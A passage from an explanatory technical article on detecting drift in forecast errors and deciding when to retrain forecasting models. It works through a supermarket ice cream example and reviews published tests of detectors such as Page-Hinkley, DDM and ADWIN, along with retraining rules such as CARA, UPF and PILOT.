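| Permanent shift in sales | Threshold | Average delay |
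|---|---|---|
| 4 portions | 295 | 111 days |
| 10 portions | 172 | 31 days |
| 20 portions | 101 | 10 days |

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues note in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) that CUSUM is optimal when the distributions before and after the change are known. A detector without this knowledge will usually take longer to detect a change at the same rate of false alarms.

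The Page-Hinkley test replaces the fixed reference with the running mean of the errors so far, $\bar{x}_i$, plus a small tolerance $\nu$:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \nu), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{i \le t} m_i > \lambda.$$

Take seven days of absolute errors, a tolerance of 1 and a threshold $\lambda$ of 20:

| Day | Error | Running mean | Error − mean − 1 | Sum | Lowest sum | Statistic |
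|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | −2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 15 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| 6 | 29 | 19 | 9 | 13 | −3 | 16 |
| 7 | 26 | 20 | 5 | 18 | −3 | 21 |

The errors jump on day 5, and the test raises an alarm on day 7. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) gives the expected delay as roughly the threshold divided by the rise in error minus the tolerance, here $20/(12-1)$, or about two days. The example takes three days, counting day 5, because the running mean rises along with the errors. For the same reason, the test can miss a slow deterioration.

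These errors are unusually steady. The absolute errors of real ice cream forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 12 portions, and a threshold of 20 would then produce a false alarm every week or two. Wang et al. criticise the test for relying on hand-tuned thresholds.

DDM, the drift detection method, was designed for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. It tracks the error rate $p_i$ since the start and its standard deviation $s_i$, remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from when the rate was lowest, and raises an alarm when

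$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3 s_{\min}.$$

To use the drift detection method (DDM) on forecasts, Derzsi and colleagues count a prediction as wrong if its absolute error exceeds the training MAE plus 1.5 times the interquartile range of the training errors. For the supermarket, that limit is about 41 portions, and a good model's error exceeds it on 4.1% of days. If sales shift by 4 portions, that share rises only to 4.5%. Wang et al. say DDM is poorly suited to regression because it sorts errors into two classes and ignores their size.

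A run of correct forecasts at the start can also cause a false alarm. DDM software typically waits for 30 observations, and with a 4.1% error rate there is a 29% chance that none of the first 30 forecasts is wrong. The lowest recorded error rate is then zero, so the next large error triggers the alarm.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older part of $n_0$ and a newer part of $n_1$ observations. If the means of the two parts differ by more than

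$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2}{\alpha'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha'}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1},$$

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors in the window, and $\alpha'$ is the significance level, which ADWIN lowers to allow for the many splits.

The formula is conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors between 0 and 1. Suppose the analysts divide the absolute errors by 100 and compare 100 old days with 100 new ones, using a significance level of 0.002 before the adjustment. The threshold is about 0.18, so the MAE would have to rise from 16 to more than 34 portions before ADWIN detected a change. Software defaults can delay detection further. *The Blind Spot Paradox* notes that the Python library River runs the test only every 32 observations, or about once a month for daily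 forecasts.

Giacomini and Rossi's 2009 forecast-breakdown test compares a model's errors after training with its errors on the training data. The "surprise loss" is the loss on a new day minus the average training loss. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a ratio above 1.645 indicates a breakdown. Suppose the supermarket's MSE was 400 over the 731 training days and 460 over the next 181. With independent normal errors, the standard error is 47, so the ratio is 1.3, which does not indicate a significant breakdown.

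A model almost always fits its training data better than new data, even in a stable system. With 20 parameters, the expected gap is $2 \times 20/731$ of the noise variance, or 22 of the 60 in this example. Giacomini and Rossi offer a correction for this overfitting. Without it, the test would find too many breakdowns in models with many parameters. Like any test based on one model's error, the test can't distinguish a changed relation from noisier sales.

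### Conformal test martingales

Detectors that check the data every day need a threshold that stays valid however long they run. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, get one by treating detection as gambling. Their null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable.

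The analysts first rank each new error $e_n$ among all the errors so far:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i: e_i < e_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i: e_i = e_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, $p_n$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that this is false. One simple bet multiplies the capital by $1 + (p_n - 0.5)$. A rank of 0.9 turns 1 into 1.4, a rank of 0.1 turns it into 0.6, and the average over all ranks is exactly 1.

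While the data are exchangeable, the capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. If it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. After a change that makes the forecasts too low, most signed errors rank near the top. If every rank were 0.9, a capital of 1 would pass 100 after 14 days. Since the analysts don't know the direction of the change in advance, Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between betting on high ranks, betting on low ranks and not betting, and shift a little of it between the three at every step.

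They tested the method on wine-quality scores, with models trained on white wines and a stream that switched from white to red. With a threshold of 100, the median detection delay was 55 wines for a neural network, 70 for a random forest and 156 for support vector regression. Ranking absolute errors instead of signed ones increased the delays to 88, 222 and 720. The fastest version, with a median delay of 29 wines, did not use the quality scores and ranked each wine by its distance from the nearest training example. This version detects changes in the inputs, which may not require retraining.

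The gambler usually loses slowly while nothing changes. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the capital halved about every 175 observations. At that rate, after two years of daily data, it would have to grow about 1,800-fold to reach 100, so a late change takes longer to detect. A CUSUM version avoids this by dividing the current capital by its lowest earlier value. This version no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time until the first one.

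Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that these methods can still be much slower than necessary. If the analysts limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay can grow in proportion to the time $T$ before the change. If they instead require an average of at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm, it can grow with $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Their method starts a new gambler at every observation, spreads each one's capital over many betting strategies, and combines the results. Its delays are approximately

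$$\frac{\ln T}{D} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily the new distribution can be told from the old one. They also proved that no method can do better when the change comes late enough. In a simulated shift of 1.2 standard deviations, $D$ is 0.72, so with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the formula gives a delay of 13 observations. For the latest changes they simulated under the first criterion, the new method was about 350 times faster than the original.

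Both methods can be used without knowing the distribution before or after the change, but they require observations that are independent or at least exchangeable. Daily sales are neither, but a good model's one-step forecast errors come closer to meeting this requirement, so it is safer to apply these methods to the errors than to the sales.

### False alarms in a stable system

An ordinary test controls the risk of a false alarm only for a single use. A test at the 1% level that runs every day averages $365 \times 0.01$, or about 3.7, false alarms a year. If the daily results were independent, the chance of a year without one would be under 3%. A chain that monitors 100 products separately would average one false alarm a day. To keep the risk for one product at 5% a year, each daily test would need a level of about 0.014%, which makes small changes very hard to detect.

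KSWIN's strict-looking settings in the building study still produce an alarm on 0.65% of days, or 2.4 days a year, when observations are independent. The alarms tend to cluster because consecutive windows share most of their data.

Fixed thresholds can cause false alarms when samples are small. The population stability index, a popular measure of input shift, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference data. Many companies treat 0.2 as the limit. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring 14 inputs without any drift. With 50 observations a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it raised one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it almost never did. This happens because, with ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 observations. A supermarket that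 checked one month of daily temperatures this way would get an index of about 0.3 on average, even if the climate and the season were unchanged.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, substantially reduced the false alarms of three other detectors. But the detailed counts are the same with and without the correction.

Autocorrelation does more damage than repetition. Suppose an hourly series has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, and the correlation fades geometrically. The number of independent observations that would give an equally precise mean is

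$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 190 \times \frac{0.1}{1.9} = 10.$$

A test that treats the 190 values as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.4. Its limit of 1.96 estimated standard errors is only 0.45 true standard errors, so a test of the mean at the nominal 5% level rejects about 65% of the time when nothing has changed.

Shuffling the data to set a threshold doesn't solve this, because it also destroys the autocorrelation. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds that gave 5% false alarms on shuffled data. With those thresholds, 68% to 99% of runs on two datasets in their original order raised an alarm before any artificial change. Dependence explained part of this, and changes already present in the data explained much of the rest. Thresholds calibrated on the data in its original order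 removed the false alarms but left almost no power to detect the artificial changes. Shuffling the supermarket's data in whole weeks keeps the dependence within each week but destroys it over longer periods.

### Seasons and dependent data

Predictable seasonal changes trigger alarms. In June, ice cream sales are higher over the latest 30 days than over the preceding 70, so KSWIN would signal a change every year, even if customers responded to temperature exactly as before. This may account for many of the 149 alarms in Munich. Comparing June with the previous June helps avoid these alarms, as does monitoring the errors of a model that has the season as an input.

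Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that non-stationarity and concept drift are not equivalent when observations depend on each other. If so, requiring a stationary series and calling any departure from it drift does not fix the problem. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) takes roughly that approach, describing non-stationarity in time series as equivalent to concept drift in data streams.

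Their first example, adapted to the supermarket, has two levels of demand. A coin toss decides whether the year starts with high or low demand, and demand switches once, on a randomly chosen day. The probability of high demand is 50% on every date, and the process is stationary. But every year contains an abrupt change, and a model trained before it fails afterwards. The change disappears only when we average over many possible years, but the supermarket observes just one.

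Conversely, a non-stationary series can be perfectly predictable. A sine wave whose random starting point is limited to part of the cycle is not stationary, because its expected value depends on the date. But two observations are almost always enough to work out where in the cycle it started, and all later forecasts are then correct.

Hinder and colleagues therefore propose defining drift in a time series as an unexpected change that a model can't cope with unless it is retrained. They call a series "consistent" if a single function from the chosen class fits all of it as well as separate functions fitted to separate periods do. Whether a series is consistent depends on the model, as with the definition of a stable system. A seasonal series, for example, is consistent if the class includes functions that capture the season, but not if it contains only constants.

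Dependence between observations also limits how precisely an analyst can date a change. With independent data, the analyst can collect more observations from a short period, but in a single autocorrelated series, 190 hours of data still contain only about as much information as 10 independent observations. A longer window adds information only by including times when the system may have been different.

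### Detection accuracy and delay in published tests

Few benchmarks measure detection on forecast errors, and their results disagree. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts the workload of 301 cloud servers and inserts artificial drift, for example by multiplying the data by 1.5 halfway through the test. In all four scenarios, ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms over 301 time steps, and Page-Hinkley raised exactly one. The sudden change did matter, because updating the model at every step lowered the error by 7.6%. The paper attributes ADWIN's lack of alarms to a threshold designed for errors that span the range from 0 to 1, whereas the errors in this test averaged about 0.17.

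In the test with the sudden change, their own detector fired 42 times over the 301 steps. It fires when the average recent error exceeds the average error on validation data. In a stable system that would happen about half the time, so firing 42 times is little evidence that it can tell drift from noise.

Detectors from the same family triggered retraining almost continually on building data. Derzsi and colleagues monitored forecasts for 35 heating and ventilation devices over one year, and ADWIN and KSWIN typically led to 14 models per air-handling unit, including the first. This was probably the maximum possible, since each retraining required at least 28 days of data and a year contains only 13 such periods. If so, the count does not show how often the devices changed. Differences in scale may explain the contrast with the cloud servers, and so may the strong seasonality of the building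 data.

*DriftGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for supply-chain forecasts. An error-based detector found 92% of the drifts but needed 12 days to separate them from normal variation. Statistical tests needed 6 days and raised more false alarms. A combination of several detectors found 97.8% in an average of 4.2 days, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, or about one unnecessary retraining a month. Derzsi and colleagues summarise an older comparison of seven detectors on regression tasks, in which Page-Hinkley and KSWIN did best on artificial series, and variants of DDM and of another error-rate method did best on real bicycle-rental data.

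Classification benchmarks are larger and give a clearer picture of the trade-offs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 observations, some without any change and others with one in the middle. EDDM is a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors. At their default settings, the results were:

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected |
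|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the subtler type of rule change | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |

Oda then tried to tune each detector so that it raised no false alarms on unchanged streams. None of the settings tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. One did for Page-Hinkley, but at that setting the test missed all the subtler changes. All the error-based detectors that could be tuned this way still raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted.

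Page-Hinkley did much worse in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which inserted drift into seven real datasets. It ranked near the bottom of 14 detectors even after tuning, while SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) also found this in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, which tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. In their test, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly.

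The forecasting model can matter as much as the detector. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, and about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. A detector tested on someone else's model may therefore behave differently on a supermarket's model.

All these classification results probably overstate how well the detectors would work on sales and electricity data, which have strong seasonal patterns and autocorrelation. The framework with seven real datasets shuffled them first, which removed both. *CaDrift* (2026) tested popular generators of artificial streams and found no serial correlation in their output.

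### When a detector stays silent

A detector may raise no alarm because it can't detect the kind of change that occurred. KSWIN applied to temperature data can't detect that customers buy less ice cream per degree, and in Oda's tests a detector that used only the inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. An error-based detector raises no alarm if the model adapts through its inputs, or if the conditions affected by the change have not occurred yet. It also needs outcomes to compute errors, and when Oda delayed these by 1,000 observations, detection came exactly 1,000 observations later. A forecast made 28 days ahead can't contribute to an alarm until four weeks after it is made.

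Even a suitable detector takes time to find a shift. Suppose sales shift by 4 portions and the analysts test the frozen model's average signed error once, at the 5% level. A test after 30 days has a 19% chance of finding the shift, and a test after 181 days has a 67% chance. If the analysts initially thought a shift of this size was as likely as no shift, a test that finds nothing raises the probability of no shift from 50% to 54% after 30 days, or to 74% after 181 days.

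Nobody can look these probabilities up for real detectors, but the analysts can estimate them with the same kind of artificial drift that they used to check the comparison of the two copies, as long as they keep the data in the original order. They should also count the detector's alarms on the unaltered data. A detector that signals on 60% of runs with a change and 55% of runs without one barely distinguishes the two, so neither its alarms nor its silence should affect the decision to retrain.

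## Rules for deciding when to retrain

Even a reliable alarm shows only that something has changed. Whether to retrain depends on how much a new model would lower future losses and on what it would cost. Retraining pays if

$$v\sum_{h=1}^{H} E\left[L_{\text{keep}}(t+h) - L_{\text{new}}(t+h)\right] > c,$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the daily losses of the current and the new model, $v$ is the cost of one unit of loss, $c$ is the cost of retraining, and $H$ is the number of days until the next retraining.

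Suppose each unit of squared error costs the supermarket one cent a day in wasted ice cream and missed sales, and each retraining costs €40, mostly for staff time. If the rival's opening leaves the old model's forecasts 10 portions too high, its squared error rises by 100, which costs €1 a day. Retraining to remove this bias would recover its cost in 40 days. A bias of 2 portions costs only 4 cents a day, so retraining to remove it would take almost three years to recover its cost.

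### Alarms that do not call for retraining

If the analysts retrain after a detector's yearly June alarm, although the model already has the right temperature effect, they waste €40.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) tested a similar case with artificial data. The points to classify moved around a plane in a repeating cycle, but the same curve always separated the two classes. A random forest that was never retrained classified 90% of the points correctly. When it was retrained after every ADWIN alarm, about 32 times, it classified 88% correctly.

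In a second version, the labelled data kept moving but the points that the model had to classify stayed in one place. The frozen model got almost all of them right, compared with 93% when ADWIN triggered retraining and 85% when DDM did. Each retraining used only the latest batch of data, which often came from a different part of the plane than the points to be classified.

Retraining can be pointless even after real drift. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a detector may correctly signal drift, but retraining would hardly improve the forecasts that customers use.

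### Fixed schedules

The simplest rule is to retrain at regular intervals. In the slow-drift example, each day of model age added $q$ to the expected squared error. The average daily cost of retraining every $r$ days, including the extra error from ageing, is therefore

$$\frac{c}{r} + \frac{vqr}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad r^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{vq}}.$$

In that example $q$ was 0.12 squared portions a day, so with the supermarket's costs the best interval is 258 days. Retraining once a year costs only 6% more than that, while retraining monthly costs over four times as much. If automation cut the cost of a retraining to 10 cents, the best interval would be 13 days. In a stable system $q$ is zero, so a longer interval always costs less.

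Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared retraining on a fixed schedule with never retraining and with five kinds of trigger. They used eight public datasets and three models: the linear DLinear, the attention-based iTransformer and the convolutional TimesNet. Each retraining started from the existing weights and used the latest 1,000 observations. Some of their mean squared errors follow, with the number of retrainings in brackets. PILOT is their own trigger.

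| Data and model | Never | Fixed schedule | KSWIN | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, DLinear | 0.1963 | 0.1957 (25) | 0.1963 (50) | 0.1962 (32) |
| Electricity, TimesNet | 0.1731 | 0.1619 (25) | 0.1626 (50) | 0.1618 (24) |
| Exchange rates, DLinear | 0.0888 | 0.0785 (7) | 0.0785 (13) | 0.0776 (23) |
| Exchange rates, iTransformer | 0.0939 | 0.1000 (7) | 0.1085 (13) | 0.1125 (21) |
| Traffic, iTransformer | 0.4754 | 0.4766 (17) | 0.4753 (32) | 0.4783 (14) |
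| Traffic, TimesNet | 0.5996 | 0.4630 (17) | 0.4577 (33) | 0.4714 (17) |

For DLinear, 25 scheduled retrainings lowered the electricity error by only 0.3%, while 7 lowered the exchange-rate error by 12%. The small electricity gain does not mean that electricity use was stable, because the same schedule lowered TimesNet's error on that data by 6.5%. TimesNet's 23% gain on the traffic data is also weak evidence of drift. Its frozen version was much worse than the frozen iTransformer, which gained nothing from retraining, so the extra training may just have corrected a poor fit.

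The frozen models also started at a disadvantage because they weren't trained on the 10% to 20% of each series just before the test, which Kwak and colleagues set aside for other purposes. The first retraining may therefore account for much of the gain.

### Monitoring the loss

Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, tested a rule that responds to changes in forecast loss. A delivery company in London needed forecasts of demand in 32 areas for each of the next day's 60 quarter-hours. For each area, the rule works as follows:

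1. Train a model on the latest 180 days and forecast the next day.
2. Use the first day's 60 losses as the reference batch.
3. Every evening, run a t-test of whether the day's average loss differs from the average in the reference batch.
4. If it doesn't, add the day's losses to the reference batch and keep the model. If it does, retrain on the latest 180 days and start a new reference batch.

The test ran from August 2019 to March 2021, so it included the first year of the pandemic. The errors below are for a random forest, averaged over the areas. They are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each absolute error by the sum of the forecast and the actual value.

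| Rule | Retrainings per area | Error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | about 580 | 22.96 |
| Loss test at the 5% level | 123 | 24.96 |
| Loss test at the 1% level | 72 | 25.34 |
| Change-point test on the losses | 8 to 21 | 27.14 |
| Every six months | about 3 | 30.48 |

Repeating the value from the same time a week earlier, which requires no trained model, gave an error of 28.28%, lower than the error from retraining twice a year. Frequent retraining was clearly better on these data.

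It is less clear that the loss test triggered retraining at good times. The error falls steadily as the number of retrainings rises, whichever rule produced them. At the 5% level, the test triggered retraining about once every five days, but Rombouts and Wilms did not compare it with a fixed five-day schedule, so the benefit of the timing can't be separated from the benefit of retraining more often.

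In a stable system, the rule would retrain far more often than necessary. When Rombouts and Wilms simulated losses whose distribution never changed, the test at the 5% level wrongly detected a change 6.7% to 7.4% of the time. Daily testing would therefore cause about 25 needless retrainings a year. Real losses are also correlated within a day, which would probably cause more. Because the test is two-sided, a day that is unusually easy to forecast can also trigger retraining.

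### Weighing staleness against cost

CARA, the cost-aware retraining algorithm that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose, estimates how much an old model costs on the cases it currently has to predict. They call these cases queries. For a query $q$, a model $M$ and a set of labelled data $D$, the estimate is

$$\psi(q, D, M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \text{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on a labelled example and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar that example is to the query. Errors on studio flats therefore add little when the query is a mansion. CARA sums $\psi$ over the current queries, once with the newest data and once with the model's training data. The staleness cost is the first sum minus the second. Subtracting the second sum prevents needless retraining when the queries have only become harder.

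The user states the cost of retraining in the same units as the staleness cost, for example a number of misclassified queries. CARA tests many thresholds on past data and picks the one with the lowest total cost. It then retrains whenever the staleness cost exceeds that threshold. A second version adds up the staleness cost since the last retraining, and a third uses the past data to choose a fixed retraining interval.

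One task was to predict whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, CARA's total cost was 8% above the lowest possible, compared with 17% for never retraining, 157% for DDM and 286% for ADWIN. On flight delays, the total cost was 6% above the lowest possible for CARA and 141% above it for never retraining.

CARA had a lower total cost because it retrained less often, not because it predicted better. On the electricity price data, it retrained 2.4 times on average and its predictions were correct 68% of the time, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and was correct 72% of the time. The comparison also favours CARA because the total cost includes the same staleness estimate that CARA minimises.

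CARA's estimate of the staleness cost has two weaknesses when the system is stable. It tends to be positive from the first day, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. It also rises when the data become noisier, although a new model would face the same noise. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) makes the second criticism, noting that CARA assumes the difficulty of the task stays constant.

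### Forecasting future performance

Regol and colleagues instead predict how well both the current model and future models will perform. They write the cost of a plan, in units of one period's loss, as

$$\alpha\,n + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{r(t),\,t},$$

where $n$ is the number of retrainings, $\alpha$ is the cost of each one, and $e_{i,t}$ is the error in period $t$ of a model trained in period $i$. The subscript $r(t)$ is the period in which the model in use at $t$ was trained.

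The UPF method starts from a table of errors for models trained in several periods and tested on several later ones. It fits a linear regression that predicts each error from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted. It then uses the spread around these predictions to estimate one distribution for the total cost of retraining now and another for the total cost of keeping the current model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining than for keeping the model, which guards against choices that could lead to a very high cost.

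On the Australian electricity prices, they tried one setting in which a retraining cost 0.9, as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong, and another in which it cost 0.1:

| Rule | Retrainings at 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
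| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often in both settings because it doesn't take the retraining cost into account. UPF adjusted to the cost, but at the lower cost it retrained less than half as often as the best schedule. Small differences in the table mean little. At the higher cost, neither CARA nor the best schedule retrained, yet their total costs differ by 0.10, which can't be due to the rules.

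Averaged over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven classification datasets. CARA was slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's advantage over the next best rule ranged from about 18% on wildlife photographs to almost nothing on restaurant reviews.

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If training one period later changes the error in any period by at most $L$, the best plan contains at most

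$$T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

retrainings. If this is below 1, the best plan is never to retrain. Suppose the supermarket could retrain every month for a year, and a month of newer training data is worth at most 20 cents a month. Since $\alpha/L$ is then 40/0.20, or 200, the limit is $12 - 14.1$, and the analysts should leave the model alone. For the slow drift above, a month of newer data is worth about €1.08 a month and the limit is 5.9. This allows up to five retrainings a year, although the best interval is 258 days, so the limit is useful mainly for ruling retraining out.

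### Learning a trigger from past errors

PILOT, the method of Kwak and colleagues, learns to predict when a forecasting model's errors are about to rise. It first runs the frozen model on data from after its training period and records, at every step, the average signed error, the absolute and squared errors, and their recent averages. A small neural network learns to predict, from the latest 24 records, the change in average squared error from the past 48 hours to the next 48. In use, PILOT triggers retraining when the network's prediction is more than one standard deviation above its running average, provided at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining.

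Kwak and colleagues ranked the seven policies on each dataset, with 1 as the best. The average ranks were:

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 |
| Fixed schedule | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 |
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 |

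With iTransformer, KSWIN, CARA and UPF all ranked below never retraining. The fixed schedule did better than most of the triggers. Many of the differences behind these ranks are small. With DLinear, PILOT's error was at most about 1% lower than the fixed schedule's, and it was slightly higher on the electricity data. PILOT's advantage was larger with iTransformer, up to 5.5% on one dataset, but was not statistically significant with TimesNet.

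To test whether timing mattered, Kwak and colleagues retrained DLinear as many times as PILOT did, but at even intervals. PILOT had the lower error on seven of eight datasets, and on four, retraining at even intervals was worse than not retraining at all. But this result conflicts with their main comparison. On one dataset, about 17 evenly spaced retrainings produced an error of 0.562, while the fixed schedule in the main comparison produced 0.451 with 16. Schedules this similar should not produce errors that differ by a quarter, so something other than timing probably affected the result.

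PILOT has no way to detect that a system is stable. Its threshold is relative to its own past scores, and if these are roughly normally distributed, about 16% will be more than one standard deviation above average even when nothing changes. This may be why it retrained DLinear 32 times on the electricity data for a gain of 0.05%.

A predicted rise in error doesn't show that retraining would help, since the coming days may be harder to forecast even with a retrained model. Kwak and colleagues tried training the network to predict the difference in loss with and without retraining instead. This required many trial retrainings on past data and made little difference to accuracy. The average error was up to 2% higher with DLinear and iTransformer and slightly lower with TimesNet.

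### Waiting for enough data after a change

Fully retraining a model immediately after a break can be too early, but a partial update can start much sooner. Suppose the rival's opening lowers sales by 10 portions, and the analysts train a new model with 20 parameters only on the days since. By the small-sample formula given earlier, the new model needs about 93 days of data before its expected error falls below the frozen model's. If the analysts instead correct only the frozen model's intercept, by its average error since the opening, the expected error is already lower after five days.

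Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test of whether enough data has arrived. Their method, CALIPER, starts after a detector's alarm and does not require any trial retraining. At each new observation, it takes these steps:

1. It normalises the data since the alarm and measures how far each earlier state is from the latest known state.
2. It gives each earlier state a weight of $e^{-\theta r}$, where $r$ is the distance and a larger $\theta$ concentrates the weight on the nearest states. It continues only if enough states still carry substantial weight at the largest $\theta$.
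3. For several values of $\theta$, it fits a small weighted regression and predicts the next observation.
4. It adds up the prediction errors for each $\theta$. If the total never rises as $\theta$ increases, it triggers retraining on the data since the alarm.

In many physical systems, similar states lead to similar next states. Once the data contain enough near neighbours of the current state, those neighbours should predict the next step better than the data as a whole.

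Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on recordings of human movement, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. They compared it with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 observations before retraining. The best fixed number varied. For one network, 512 gave the lowest error on the chemical plant and the highest on human movement. CALIPER was usually close to the best of the three. In most cases it also did better than updating the network a little after every observation, though those small updates worked slightly better for a Transformer on the car data.

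CALIPER suits ice cream sales less well. In a linear system with noise, a single regression on all the data is the best predictor, so concentrating on near neighbours would tend to raise the error. CALIPER might therefore never trigger retraining, however much data arrived. It also discards all data from before the alarm, which can raise the error after a small break and certainly does after a false alarm.

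Dropping old data sometimes makes forecasts much more accurate. Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, forecast a building's electricity use with a network trained only on data since the last detected change in the network's inputs. The mean absolute error was 44% lower than with training on the whole history. They did not compare this method with a fixed schedule or a fixed rolling window.

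### Drift-triggered retraining for bank servers

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested triggered retraining on forecasts of processor and memory use for eight servers at the bank ING. Each of the 16 series had its own model, which forecast the next two weeks. ING retrained the models every month. The alternative was to check the FEDD detector at the end of each week and retrain only if it had signalled drift.

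FEDD avoided 50% to 67% of the retrainings. Compared with monthly retraining, accuracy changed by −19.2% to +6.7%. Accuracy improved for seven series, fell for eight and stayed the same for one, with an average loss of 0.8%.

The two largest losses, 19.2% for memory and 5.7% for processor use, both came from one server, Machine 3, whose data changed suddenly and often. FEDD has to collect a new reference window after each alarm, and while doing so it missed another large change. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also suggest that the first triggered retraining came too early, when the training data contained little of the new pattern. They recommend retraining on a regular schedule for series like these and triggered retraining for the rest.

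With Machine 3 excluded, triggered retraining was 0.9% more accurate on average. But this doesn't show that FEDD triggered retraining at the right times, because halving the number of retrainings by retraining every two months might have worked equally well.

### The delay before a new model is in use

The tests so far mostly assume that a new model is deployed as soon as a rule triggers retraining. At the bank BGL BNP Paribas, it typically takes 10 days to learn the correct outcome for a transaction and another 28 days to check and deploy a new model. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured how such delays affect retraining rules.

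On the bank's data, the best rule's score fell from 0.591 without delays to 0.587 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification. The bank considers even differences this small important. The ranking of the rules also changed, so the best detector in a test without delays may not be the best in practice. With delays, one error-based detector scored higher using 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did using 136. When at most seven retrainings were allowed, fixed schedules did best.

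On the Australian electricity prices, no retraining rule beat the frozen model with the same 38-day delay, not even retraining every 10 days. With a total delay of 10 days, triggers based on forecast errors beat the frozen model only when they led to at least 12 retrainings.

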